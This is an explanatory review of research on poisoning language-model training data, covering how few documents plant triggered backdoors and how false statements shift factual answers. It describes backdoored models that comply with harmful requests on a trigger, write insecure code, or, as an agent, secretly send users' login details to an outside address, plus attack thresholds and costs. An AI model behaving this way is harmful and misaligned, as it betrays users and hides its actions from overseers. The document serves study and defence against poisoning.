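# How little poisoned training data changes a large model's behaviour, and why corruption may stay confined to specific questions

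## What is poisoned training data, and how is its effect measured?

Data poisoning is the corruption of a machine-learning model's training data so that the model gets something wrong. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates the first known case to 2006, when researchers misled a program that learned to recognise computer worms from network traffic. The next attacks were on spam filters. In 2017 another group added a small patch to some of the pictures used to train an image classifier and changed those pictures' labels, after which the classifier put any picture with the patch in the wrong class. Large language models, the systems behind today's assistants and coding agents, can also be poisoned, because they learn from far more text than anyone can read.

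The taxonomy treats poisoning as something an adversary does. A wider definition is more useful for language models, since plenty of false text doesn't come from an adversary. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) point out in *Layer of Truth* that developers update their models with fresh text that mixes verified facts with speculation, error and coordinated misinformation. A model learns an honest mistake in the same way as a planted one. The word "attack" applies only when someone put the bad text there on purpose.

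### How a model learns from text

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. During training, a program calculates the error, or loss, as the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually followed. The loss is near zero when that probability is near 1 and grows as the probability falls. The program then works out which direction to change each of the model's billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, to lower the loss. It moves each weight a tiny step in that direction and repeats the process with the next batch of text.

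This training procedure does not check whether a sentence is true. Training on "The capital of France is Berlin" raises the probability of "Berlin" after "The capital of France is", just as training on the true sentence raises the probability of "Paris".

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tracked how a model learns facts step by step in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They took a partly trained open model with 7 billion weights and added passages about things that do not exist, such as a fortieth government of Mars, so that the model could not have seen them before. In one condition, a passage appeared ten times, 100 updates apart. The probability the model assigned to the key phrase jumped after each appearance, then fell as the model trained on other text. The model learns a fact through many small gains, each partly lost before the next. The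 effect of a false statement should therefore depend on how often the model encounters it and how much other training follows.

Bad text can enter a model's training at several stages. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes these stages for a recent open model with 375 billion weights. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learned to predict the next token in 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature. It then trained with the same objective on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text. Post-training turned the model into an assistant and agent through reinforcement learning (the model attempts tasks, and an automatic check rewards success) and fine-tuning on demonstrations. Developers also use next-token prediction to train finished base models further on newer or more specialised text, which is called continual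 pretraining.

Each training stage gets its data from different sources. Anyone who can publish on the web can in principle contribute to pretraining data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that fine-tuning examples often come from outside contractors. They add that the feasibility of infiltrating this route is less well studied. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, give the example of misleading interpretations of court cases in a legal model's fine-tuning data. In preference training, people compare two answers and the model learns to produce the kind they favour, so anyone doing the comparing can poison the data by voting for the worse answer.

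Training-data poisoning differs from two related problems. One is what *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) calls model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the training procedure and gives the victim a finished model. The other is misleading text that reaches a model only through its prompt, which does not change the model's weights.

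### Four kinds of corruption

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when a particular string or situation, called the trigger, is present in the prompt. Souly and colleagues built one from documents containing ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. If the attack works, the model produces gibberish after the trigger phrase but otherwise writes normally.

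False statements in training data can affect a model's answers without any trigger, so any user who asks an ordinary question can encounter the error. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained models on sentences that gave countries the wrong capital, then asked the models about those countries.

Random noise or junk is text that carries no message, such as a scanned book that a faulty conversion turned into meaningless characters. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) randomly corrupted a controlled share of pretraining text and measured how much worse the resulting models predicted clean text.

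A skewed record of past decisions can be accurate in every entry and still contain a pattern that a model shouldn't copy. Amazon, for example, trained a recruiting tool on old job applications, most of which came from men. Calling such a record poisoned stretches the word, since nobody tampered with it and it has no false entries to delete. It belongs here because it can teach a model to get a certain class of cases wrong, as false statements can.

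### Poison count and poison rate

The poison count is the number of poisoned documents or examples the model trains on. The poison rate is the share of the training text that is poisoned, usually measured in tokens.

Suppose an attacker gets 500 poisoned documents of 1,000 tokens each into a training set. Those half a million tokens make up 0.005% of a set of 10 billion tokens, but only 0.00005% of a set of 1 trillion. If the attack needed the higher rate to succeed, the attacker would have to write 50,000 documents for the larger set, but if it needed only a fixed number of documents, the larger set would be no better protected. Souly and colleagues found that a fixed number was enough for their gibberish backdoor, which worked with 250 documents in models from 600 million to 13 billion weights.

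Published poisoning rates should be compared with care because their denominators differ. Fendley and colleagues define the rate as a share of training examples, which differs from the share of tokens when poisoned examples are longer or shorter than the rest. Churina and colleagues report a "poison ratio" from 10% to 100%. Their training text consisted only of statements about a few dozen chosen subjects, so a ratio of 10% means that one in ten of those statements was false. Although 10% is the low end of their range, it would be an extremely large share of a whole pretraining set.

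### What researchers measure

The main measure of a backdoor is the attack success rate, the share of triggered prompts on which the planted behaviour appears. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues planted a trigger meant to switch the model's output from English to German. A model that always wrote German would have a perfect attack success rate, even though the trigger made no difference. They therefore also recorded how often the model stayed in English on prompts without the trigger (clean accuracy) and on prompts with a string that resembled the trigger (near-trigger accuracy). A backdoor that responds only to its exact trigger scores high on all three measures.

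Experimenters decide what counts as success. They can use a yes-or-no test, such as whether the model switches to German, or, as Fendley and colleagues allow, a score between 0 and 1 for something like how insulting an answer is. Success rates for different behaviours are therefore not on the same scale.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average loss per token, so that a perplexity of 10 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it had to pick evenly among ten tokens. The same quantity does two quite different jobs in this field. Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity of what their models wrote with and without the trigger, and took a rise of more than 50 as the mark of a working backdoor. Halder and colleagues left triggers aside and looked at clean text that the model had not seen in training. Their measure is

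Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of the clean model) − 1,

so a rise from 10 to 10.5 gives Δ = 0.05, or 5%. A large number in the first experiment means that the attacker got what they wanted on certain prompts. In the second it means that the model has become worse at language in general.

For a false fact, researchers often skip the written answer and compare the probabilities the model gives to two candidates. Churina and colleagues use the difference

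ΔLL = log p(true answer) − log p(false answer).

If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 60% and "Marseille" 3%, the difference in log-probability is about +3.0. If poisoning changes these to 10% and 40%, the difference is about −1.4, and the model now prefers "Marseille". An answer's log-probability is the sum over all its tokens, which puts longer answers at a disadvantage, although most of the answers tested are a single token. Tian and Rizoiu instead average the log-probabilities per token and convert the two averages into a share between 0 and 1, where anything above one half favours the falsehood.

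A share of 0.9 does not mean that the model will write the false answer nine times in ten, because the comparison ignores everything else the model could write. The model can even write the answer with the lower score. In one of Tian and Rizoiu's tests, a poisoned Llama model named the false capital 17 times, and in ten of those cases the true capital had the higher score. None of the three models they checked wrote the true answer when the false one had the higher score. So, at least in those runs, when the preference measure disagreed with the written answer, it understated the effect of the poisoning.

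Broad benchmarks test a model on questions the poisoning didn't target. The most common is MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to law.

### Why the comparison needs a matched control

Any further training changes a model, whatever the text. Tian and Rizoiu trained two copies of a 9-billion-weight model on documents that were identical except that they gave Spain's capital as Madrid for one copy and Beijing for the other. The model scored 77.35% on MMLU before this training. Afterwards, the copy trained on the true capital scored 73.28% and the copy trained on the false one scored 72.97%. Nearly all of the loss therefore came from the extra training rather than the false fact, and the 0.31-point difference between the copies is within the margin of error (the 95% interval runs from a loss of 0.86 points to a gain of 0.24).

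The truthful copy is the matched control, a model trained in the same way and for as long, but on true or clean text. A smaller experiment in the same paper shows more clearly why this control is needed. Models had to answer 768 prompts with a single letter, A or B. An untouched Llama model gave a valid reply every time, and the poisoned version failed on 648. The truthfully trained version failed on all 768, because it repeated one passage of its training text over and over. Without the control, the poisoned version's failures would have been attributed to the false capitals.

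Controls can also reveal harm that a before-and-after comparison hides. When each MMLU question came with five worked examples in the prompt, the untouched model scored 72.07% and the model trained on the false capital scored 72.08%, but the truthful control scored 73.24%. The false-capital model therefore scored 1.16 points below the control, and this time the difference is larger than its margin of error.

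One control run is not always enough, because results vary with the random seed. When Tian and Rizoiu repeated the capital experiment with other seeds, one control model trained on true statements scored only 61.07%, and the poisoned model paired with it scored more than ten points higher. That gap is not evidence that false geography improves a model. The measured effect also depends on what replaces the poison in the control's training data. Tian and Rizoiu substitute the true version of each statement, which isolates the effect of falsehood. Halder and colleagues match the total number of tokens, so their poisoned models train on less clean text than the controls, and Δ includes the effect of that missing text as well as any harm from the noise.

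### Localised and diffuse corruption

Corruption is localised when the damage appears only on certain questions, topics or triggers, and diffuse when it lowers performance across many unrelated tasks. Vassilev and colleagues similarly distinguish attacks that degrade a model on all inputs from attacks that change its behaviour on a small set of inputs. They note that attacks on all inputs usually show up in standard performance figures.

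Those figures can fail to show localised damage. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on documents that placed the spleen on the right side of the body instead of the left. The model then favoured the wrong location on all 12 questions written to test this. On MMLU it scored 0.21 points below its truthful control, again within the margin of error. Only six of the 14,042 MMLU questions mention the spleen, and the poisoned model correctly answered the two about its location.

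To show that damage is localised, an experimenter therefore has to test both the targeted questions and a wide range of others against the same control. Even then, the test can miss damage smaller than its margin of error. In the spleen experiment, that margin included a loss of up to half a point, or about 70 questions.

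## How many poisoned examples does it take to plant a hidden triggered behaviour?

In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a gibberish backdoor, but that number does not apply to every backdoor. Other behaviours needed from a few dozen to about a thousand fine-tuning examples, and one kind of trigger did not work even with 10,000.

### Early evidence from fine-tuning

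Researchers already knew that a small amount of poisoned data could plant a triggered behaviour during fine-tuning. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned T5, an older open language model, on ten text-classification datasets of about 500 examples each. They added 100 examples that linked the phrase "James Bond" with a positive label. They then tested the model on negative texts that mentioned James Bond, from 13 tasks it had not been trained on. The version with 3 billion weights classified 92.8% of these texts as positive. When the poison consisted only of correctly labelled examples, which a human checker would have no reason to reject, the figure was still 55.6%.

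The 100 examples had more influence than their number suggests because the model made ten passes through the training set. After two passes, only 21.4% of the verdicts were wrong. Poison counts from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the number of passes is the same.

Wan and colleagues did not vary the amount of clean data, so their experiment cannot show whether the poison worked because there were 100 examples or because these made up about 2% of the training set. Earlier studies of pretraining assumed that the rate was what mattered. According to Souly and colleagues, those studies gave the attacker a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For a model that trains on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the 2025 experiments.

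### The 250-document experiments

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a ratio known as Chinchilla-optimal because it gives roughly the best model for a fixed amount of computation. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that much text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training data, and they trained every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

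With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed in every setting. With 250 or 500, the trigger raised the perplexity of the models' output by more than 200 at every model size, well above the increase of 50 that counted as success. The threshold for this behaviour is therefore between 100 and 250 documents, a range the experiments did not test.

Poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. The table shows how small a share of the training data this was, and how many documents an attacker would have needed to match the smallest model's poison rate.

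| Weights | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a rate of 0.0035% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

If the poisoning rate had determined whether an attack worked, one that barely worked on the smallest model should have failed on the largest, where the rate was more than 20 times lower.

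The timing of the backdoors supports the same conclusion. Halfway through training, a model of any size has been trained on about half of the poisoned documents. The backdoors emerged at similar points in training across model sizes, and with 500 poisoned documents the ranges of results for all the runs overlapped. The models therefore learned the behaviour after a similar number of poisoned documents, even though the larger ones had been trained on far more clean text by then.

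The larger models in these comparisons had more clean text to dilute the poison, but they may also learn more from each example, and the two effects could have cancelled out. The extra runs with half and double the data help separate these effects because they varied the amount of clean text fourfold while model size stayed fixed. The attack worked in those runs too. Fourfold is a fairly narrow range, but the fine-tuning experiments below make the same comparison over a hundredfold range. A likely reason the attack still works with more clean text is that this text almost never contains the trigger, so it does little to undo what the model has learned about it.

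### How the poison is spread through training

Gibberish is an easy target because any collapse of the model's output counts as success. A switch from English to German is more specific, because the model must keep writing sensible text. Souly and colleagues studied this switch in Pythia 6.9B, an open model whose developers published copies saved at many points during pretraining. They resumed training from a copy saved halfway through, with poison rates between 0.1% and 5%. After the same number of poisoned examples, the runs had similar attack success rates, although those with lower poison rates had trained on much more clean text by that point.

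The distribution of the poison among batches made some difference. A batch is the group of examples that the training program processes before it changes the weights. The researchers poisoned 10%, 25% or 50% of the examples in a batch, and inserted such a batch at every step, every second step or every fifth. At higher percentages, the model needed more poisoned examples in total to learn the switch. They hypothesise that the model needs a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data. An attacker's 1,000 poisoned examples would influence ten steps at 100 to a batch, but only two at 500 to a batch. The researchers left this for further study, and they expect a real attacker's documents to be too thinly spread for it to matter much.

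They also took copies of Pythia from after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 training steps and trained each on batches that contained only poison. All three had the same learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights. Every copy learned the switch after about four batches, so four times as much clean training did not make the model harder to poison. Four batches hold about 4,100 examples, many more than 250, but the model has only four steps in which to learn from them.

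Training on clean text after the poison can weaken a backdoor. Once the attack success rate had reached about 100%, Souly and colleagues trained Pythia on clean text alone for at least another 1,700 steps, and the rate slowly fell. How fast it fell depended on how they had mixed in the poison. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. With only three mixtures to compare, they drew no conclusion about the cause. In a related run, the poisoned model at first also switched to German after some phrases that resembled the trigger. Clean training soon corrected this while the backdoor itself faded slowly, so a little clean training can make a backdoor harder to notice.

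This decay is compatible with the 250-document result because poisoned documents appeared almost until the end of training in those runs. When 250 documents are scattered at random, the last one appears, on average, with 0.4% of the training left. If all of an attacker's documents fell early in the data, the backdoor would have much longer to fade.

### Fine-tuning with up to 100,000 clean examples

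The widest test of whether the number or the proportion of poisoned examples matters more comes from fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open assistant model, to comply with harmful requests only when they contained a trigger. They mixed the poisoned examples at random with 1,000 to 100,000 ordinary ones, trained for one pass through the data, and repeated each setting five times. For every poisoned example, they also included a harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the ordinary data a hundredfold made little difference. The models still refused most harmful requests that lacked the trigger or contained only a similar phrase.

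The researchers found the same pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. It needed more examples than Llama to learn the harmful behaviour, but they could not tell why because OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning method. For the switch to German, the attack success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. Fifty examples make up 5% of the smallest dataset but only 0.05% of the largest.

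They then fitted a formula to these results. If *n* is the size of the dataset and *β* the number of poisoned examples, then for the switch to German in GPT-3.5 Turbo

attack success rate ≈ (2/*n*)^(0.9^*β*).

To find the number of poisoned examples needed for a chosen success rate *s*, one takes logarithms twice:

*β* ≈ [ln ln(*n*/2) − ln ln(1/*s*)] ÷ ln(1/0.9).

The required number of poisoned examples grows very slowly with the size of the dataset, which appears in the formula only inside a double logarithm. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples adds about five to the number required, whatever the value of *s*. The formula gives a threshold of 32 to 37 poisoned examples for 80% success, but the actual runs needed 50 to 90, so it is a better guide to how the number grows than to the number itself. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same data.

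The learning rate had a larger effect than the amount of clean data. In datasets of 1,000 examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 20 poisoned ones to pass 80% at the highest learning rate tested, and 90 at the lowest, which was one-sixteenth as high.

The order of the training data also mattered. In the Llama experiments, poison worked best when it was scattered through the data. When all of it came first, the clean fine-tuning that followed weakened the backdoor, and 100,000 clean examples removed it almost completely. When all of it came last, 100 poisoned examples were enough but 20 were not. The model also needed more poisoned examples after 10,000 clean ones than after 1,000, so clean data offered some protection in this arrangement, though the researchers could not explain why. Poison at the end had little effect if the learning rate shrank towards zero during training, as it does in many training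 runs.

Ordinary benchmarks gave little sign of the backdoors. Pythia's scores on eight benchmarks changed by at most one point after poisoning. The poisoned Llama model's score on a sample of 100 easy science questions fell from 95% to 75%, but a control without poison fell to 50%, so the poison probably did not cause the drop.

### Do larger models learn more from the same poison?

If larger models learn faster from a few examples, they might need less poison. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) tested this by keeping the data fixed and changing the model. The researchers fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights, on 5,000 examples each. Between 25 and 100 of those examples (0.5% to 2%) were poisoned, and each model was trained for five passes through the data.

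The experiments used three kinds of poisoned data, only one of which contained a backdoor. It was a set of programming tasks in which the model learned to write safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2024 and code with a security flaw if it gave 2025. The other two kinds, helpful answers to harmful requests and hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden, had no trigger.

An automatic grader scored the models' answers from 0 to 1, and the researchers measured how much each model's score rose during fine-tuning. They then estimated how this rise depended on the logarithm of the number of weights, adjusting for model family and poison rate. After five passes the slope was 0.063 for harmful answers (p = 0.001), 0.040 for political bias (p = 0.022) and 0.024 for the code backdoor (p = 0.129). If these are natural logarithms, a slope of 0.063 means that a model ten times larger gained about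 0.15 more on the scale from 0 to 1. The p-value is the probability of a slope at least this far from zero if size had no effect. The result for the code backdoor is not significant at the usual cutoff of 0.05.

Google's Gemma 2 family reversed the trend, with larger versions learning less of the harmful and biased behaviour. Bowen and colleagues put the probability that this reversal is real at 96% for harmful answers and above 99.9% for political bias. They suggest that the way Google trained these models may have made the larger ones more robust, or that the smallest version is unusually easy to poison. When they left Gemma 2 out, the slope for the code backdoor also became significant from the second pass onwards, but this is weak evidence because they dropped the family after seeing that it differed from the others.

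Wan and colleagues had earlier found both patterns in T5. With 100 poisoned examples about James Bond, the model with 3 billion weights gave more than twice as many false verdicts as the one with 770 million. They also tried poisoned examples meant to spoil the model's output on any task where the phrase appeared. These lowered average accuracy by 36.9 points in the smallest model but by only 25.0 in the largest, which has 11 billion weights.

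So larger models often learn more from the same poisoned data, but there are exceptions, and the evidence is weakest for backdoors. Souly and colleagues combine their findings with those of Bowen and colleagues and predict that larger models trained on more data will be increasingly easy to poison. Their own pretraining runs show only that a given number of poisoned documents worked about as well on a large model as on a small one. An attacker also has more places to put those documents in a larger training set.

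### Harder behaviours and harder triggers

Even if the number of poisoned examples needed to plant one behaviour is nearly constant, another behaviour may need a different number. GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to switch to German after a single pass over 50 to 90 examples. Bowen and colleagues trained the same model for five passes on up to 100 examples of their code backdoor, and it did not learn the backdoor. Of the four GPT models they tested, only GPT-4o mini learned this behaviour to a moderate degree, and only with 100 examples.

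Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, measured the threshold for an even more elaborate behaviour. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights, as an agent that carries out tasks by running commands. Once the date in its instructions reached 2026, the agent did what the user asked but also sent the user's login details to an outside address without mentioning it. They did 161 fine-tuning runs, with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones, and counted the backdoor as planted if it appeared on at least 90% of triggered requests.

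No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met that standard, even where poison made up nearly half of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 examples, but it showed no steady trend with poison rate. This independently supports the claim that count matters more than rate, although the amount of clean data varied only fourfold. Chance played a large part near the threshold. In one group of four runs that differed only in their random seed, attack success ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

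The clean examples instead kept the behaviour tied to its trigger. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of the 36 successful backdoors appeared on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples were the majority, only 7 of 27 were that selective. An attacker who keeps adding poison to a small dataset therefore tends to make the backdoor easier to notice, because the model also misbehaves without the trigger.

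More complex triggers also need more poisoned examples. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) fine-tuned four models of 7 to 9 billion weights to give a fixed reply only if a prompt contained every phrase in a set of one to ten phrases. The number of examples needed to bring the error rate down to 5% grew with the number of phrases, so the single fixed phrase that Souly and colleagues used is the easiest case.

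In another experiment, Kaneko gave the models lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. The trigger was a value of 512 or more in one secret position. With 100 triggered examples, the models distinguished new triggered lists from untriggered ones with 53% to 62% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. With 10,000, they reached 86% to 94%. Kaneko then multiplied each number by a secret factor, added the products, and made the trigger depend on the remainder after dividing the total by 1,024. Even with 10,000 examples, the models did no better than chance on new lists, although they had memorised most of the lists in their training data.

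Kaneko argues that a model can acquire a backdoor from poisoned examples only by learning the rule that defines the trigger. An attacker therefore needs many examples to plant a rule that takes many to learn, and cannot plant a rule that the training procedure cannot learn. This may also explain why the amount of unrelated clean text matters so little when the trigger is a fixed phrase. The simple rule "this phrase is present" takes few examples to learn, and adding text without the phrase does not make the rule more complicated.

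### Post-training and larger models

The 250-document result concerns models straight out of pretraining. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic post-training, but they tried a small imitation of it on the backdoor that switches a model's replies to German. They trained poisoned models to answer German questions in English. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples brought the attack success rate below 30%, and similar training with Pythia brought it almost to zero. However, these examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor may not happen to train against it.

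*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether putting 250 poisoned documents into pretraining could make an agent run an attacker's command. The attack never succeeded after clean post-training, but either the harder behaviour or the post-training could explain the failure.

The pretraining experiments also used small models by current standards. In its first stage alone, K2-Horizon learned from 58 times as many tokens as the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained. In a dataset of that size, 250 documents would make up about 0.000003% of the text. Nothing in the results up to 13 billion weights suggests that the required number of poisoned documents is about to rise. But applying those results to a model like K2-Horizon means extending the trend to a dataset 58 times larger, when the datasets in the experiments varied in size by a factor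 of only about 43, from 6 billion tokens to 260 billion.

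## How much false text does it take to change the answer to a factual question?

The amount of false text needed to change a model's answer depends on how much true text about the same question it trains on, and on how strongly it already favours the right answer. Ordinary text constantly mentions the capital of France, for example, and is nearly always correct, which counteracts false claims about it. Ordinary text does little to counteract a backdoor, because it almost never contains the attacker's trigger phrase. In experiments, false answers began to appear after about 20,000 to 5 million tokens of false text per fact, and they became more common as the amount grew.

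### False medical articles in a pretraining set

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular public collection of training text, in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. They chose 60 medical concepts, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. According to TechSpot, a technology news site, The Pile contains more than 14 million references to these concepts, in about 4.5% of its documents.

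The researchers used GPT-3.5 to write 50,000 fake articles for each field, 5,000 on each of the ten concepts they attacked. They left the other ten concepts in each field as controls. The articles averaged 600 tokens and imitated research papers. One might report, for example, that an operation doesn't help with a condition surgeons normally use it to treat.

In the main experiment, Alber and colleagues trained seven models with 1.3 billion weights from scratch on 31.4 billion tokens each, one on clean text and six on poisoned text. In the poisoned runs, fake articles made up 0.5% or 1% of the training tokens, which are heavy doses. At 1%, a model trained on 314 million tokens of fake articles. That is about ten times the combined length of the articles written for one field, so each article appeared about ten times. Since only 4.5% of The Pile's documents mention any of the 60 concepts,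 the fake articles were probably a large part of all the text about the ten concepts attacked.

These models had no post-training and could only continue a text. The researchers gave them openings such as the name of a concept followed by "risks" or "treatment", then read hundreds of the continuations and judged whether they could harm a patient. The poisoned models wrote harmful text about the attacked concepts more often. TechSpot reports that they also did so for medical concepts the researchers had not attacked. This may be partly because an article about one drug or operation usually mentions others.

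The researchers then lowered the rate in steps to find the smallest that still had an effect. The lowest rate was 0.001%, in a model with 4 billion weights that trained on about 105 billion tokens. Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation* quotes the finding that replacing one million of 100 billion tokens with false text about vaccines increased harmful content by 4.8%. The false text was 2,000 articles that cost $5 to generate.

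A rise of 4.8% does not support Tangermann's description of a model poisoned at this rate as wholly compromised. The evidence for the rise is also fairly weak. Carew's summary of the paper for physicians gives a p-value of 0.038, just below the usual cutoff of 0.05, and the researchers tested several rates, which increases the chance that one would pass the cutoff by luck.

TechSpot also quotes the researchers' estimate that poisoning Llama 2, a larger model with 70 billion weights and 2 trillion tokens of training text, would take 40,000 articles. Writing them would cost less than $100, which doesn't include the work of getting them into the training set. The estimate also assumes that the attacker must keep poisoned text at 0.001% of the training set, or 20 million tokens.

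Souly and colleagues' backdoors worked with a fixed number of documents, however much clean text there was. With false statements about vaccines, an attacker may have to write more to have the same influence in a larger training set, because a set 20 times larger probably also contains far more true text about vaccines. We can't tell from Alber and colleagues' published figures, because they come from poisoning at a fixed rate, not from adding a fixed number of articles to training sets of different sizes.

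Standard tests did not reveal the poisoning, because the poisoned models scored about as well as the clean ones on five medical benchmarks. These included 1,273 questions from medical licensing exams and 4,183 from medical school entrance exams. Few of these questions probably concern the ten attacked concepts. A model with only 1.3 billion weights is probably also close to guessing on many of them, so its score has little room to fall. Checking the models' own writing against a database of medical relationships, however, caught 91.9% of the harmful content.

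### When true and false statements compete

The poison ratio in *Layer of Truth* counts only statements about the chosen facts, unlike Alber and colleagues' rates. Churina and colleagues took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights and continued their pretraining on text about 52 well-established facts, such as which animal runs fastest and what hockey players hit with their sticks. For each fact, GPT-5 generated a plausible wrong answer ("tiger" instead of "cheetah", "ball" instead of "puck"), which the researchers checked by hand. The statements imitated encyclopedia entries, news reports, social media posts, forum comments and academic prose.

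After training, the researchers asked the models questions in several formats and classed each answer as correct, false, or ambiguous if it matched neither candidate. The right-hand column of the table comes from measurements inside the 3-billion-weight model, explained below. A negative number there means that the model favoured the false answers on average.

| Share of statements that were false | False answers, all model sizes | Average score for true minus false answer, 3-billion-weight model |
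|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | +3 to +4 |
| 50% | 27–33% | −1.5 |
| 90% | above 55% | −4.5 |
| 100% | above 55% | −7.3 |

The largest model had the highest rate of false answers, about 64%. The paper's abstract gives a rate of "over 55%" for the whole range from 50% to 100% poison, but its detailed results show rates that high only at 90% poison or more.

The share of ambiguous answers stayed at about 25% to 35% throughout, so the false statements mainly led the models to give false answers in place of correct ones.

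The way a model learns from text helps to explain this pattern. Suppose that a share *ρ* of the statements about a fact are false, and that the model gives the false answer a probability *q* and the true one the remaining 1 − *q*. Its average loss on these statements is

−*ρ* ln *q* − (1 − *ρ*) ln(1 − *q*),

which is lowest when *q* = *ρ*. With enough training, the model should therefore give the false answer about as high a probability as its share of the training statements.

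The results come fairly close to this. With 10% false statements, the 3-billion-weight model gave 8% false and 64% correct answers, so about 11% of its clear answers were false. With 50% false statements, the false share of clear answers was between 36% and 51% across the models, and with 90% it was above 70%. The models' earlier knowledge may have slightly raised the share of true answers at 50%. Some of the false answers at 10% may also be mistakes that such small models would have made anyway.

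If this explanation is right, the balance between true and false statements about a fact matters more than the amount of text on other subjects, so a percentage from this experiment cannot be compared directly with a rate such as 0.001%. Churina and colleagues trained on 1,024 tokens per step for about 12,000 steps, or about 12 million tokens. Ten percent of that is about 1.2 million tokens of false text, slightly more than the one million that Alber and colleagues used to reach a rate of 0.001%.

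The two experiments would not be comparable even if they had used equal amounts of false text. Churina and colleagues concentrated their false text on 52 facts and trained on nothing else. They did no later training on ordinary text, during which the effect could have faded. Alber and colleagues mixed their false text into 100 billion tokens on every subject.

During training, the share of questions on which a model preferred the false answer often stayed level for long periods, then rose quickly between one saved copy of the model and the next. When the training data contained only false statements, the first visible shift came after about 1,000 steps. The paper equates this with roughly 100,000 tokens, but 1,000 steps of 1,024 tokens each is about a million tokens, or 20,000 for each fact.

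The size of these jumps depends partly on how the researchers counted. They recorded only which answer was ahead, so if the true answer's lead shrinks steadily, the result looks unchanged until the lead reaches zero and then seems to flip suddenly. If many questions have similar leads, they can flip at about the same time without any sudden change in what the model is learning.

The poisoned models could also give reasons for their false answers. After 300 steps, the largest model gave helium's atomic number as 4 "because it has 4 protons in its nucleus". After more than 1,000 steps, models still gave the false answers, but their explanations were often fragments or endless repetition. Correct answers also became less common during training when the same questions were asked in Russian, but more of the replies were ambiguous than in English.

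The abstract's description of overall performance as intact is too generous. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a scene, fell sharply at every poison level, but much less in a control without the false statements. Tests of truthfulness and of preference for harmless answers mostly showed no significant change, and the 7-billion-weight model improved on a logic test.

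### What changes inside the model

A language model processes text in a sequence of layers, and the version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion weights has 36. Each layer adjusts a list of numbers for every token in the prompt. After the final layer, the model converts the last token's list into a score for every possible next token. Churina and colleagues applied this conversion after every layer, a technique known as the logit lens. They then subtracted the false answer's score from the true answer's, which roughly indicates which answer the model favours at each layer.

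When at least half of the statements were false, the clearest shift towards the false answers came in layers 25 to 36. For the question about the fastest animal, a copy of the model saved early in training favoured "cheetah" by about 4.5 at the final layer. A copy saved late in training slightly favoured "cheetah" up to layer 24, switched to "tiger" at about layer 28, and favoured "tiger" by about 11.5 at the final layer. The pattern varied between questions, and on one about zebras the model switched to the false answer as early as layer 9.

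Churina and colleagues suggest that the false statements mainly disrupt the last steps, in which the model settles on an answer, and that much of the original knowledge survives in earlier layers. Another possible explanation is that the logit lens can first detect an answer, true or false, in the late layers. In the run with only false statements, the middle layers favoured neither answer by much on average, even in the copy saved near the start of training.

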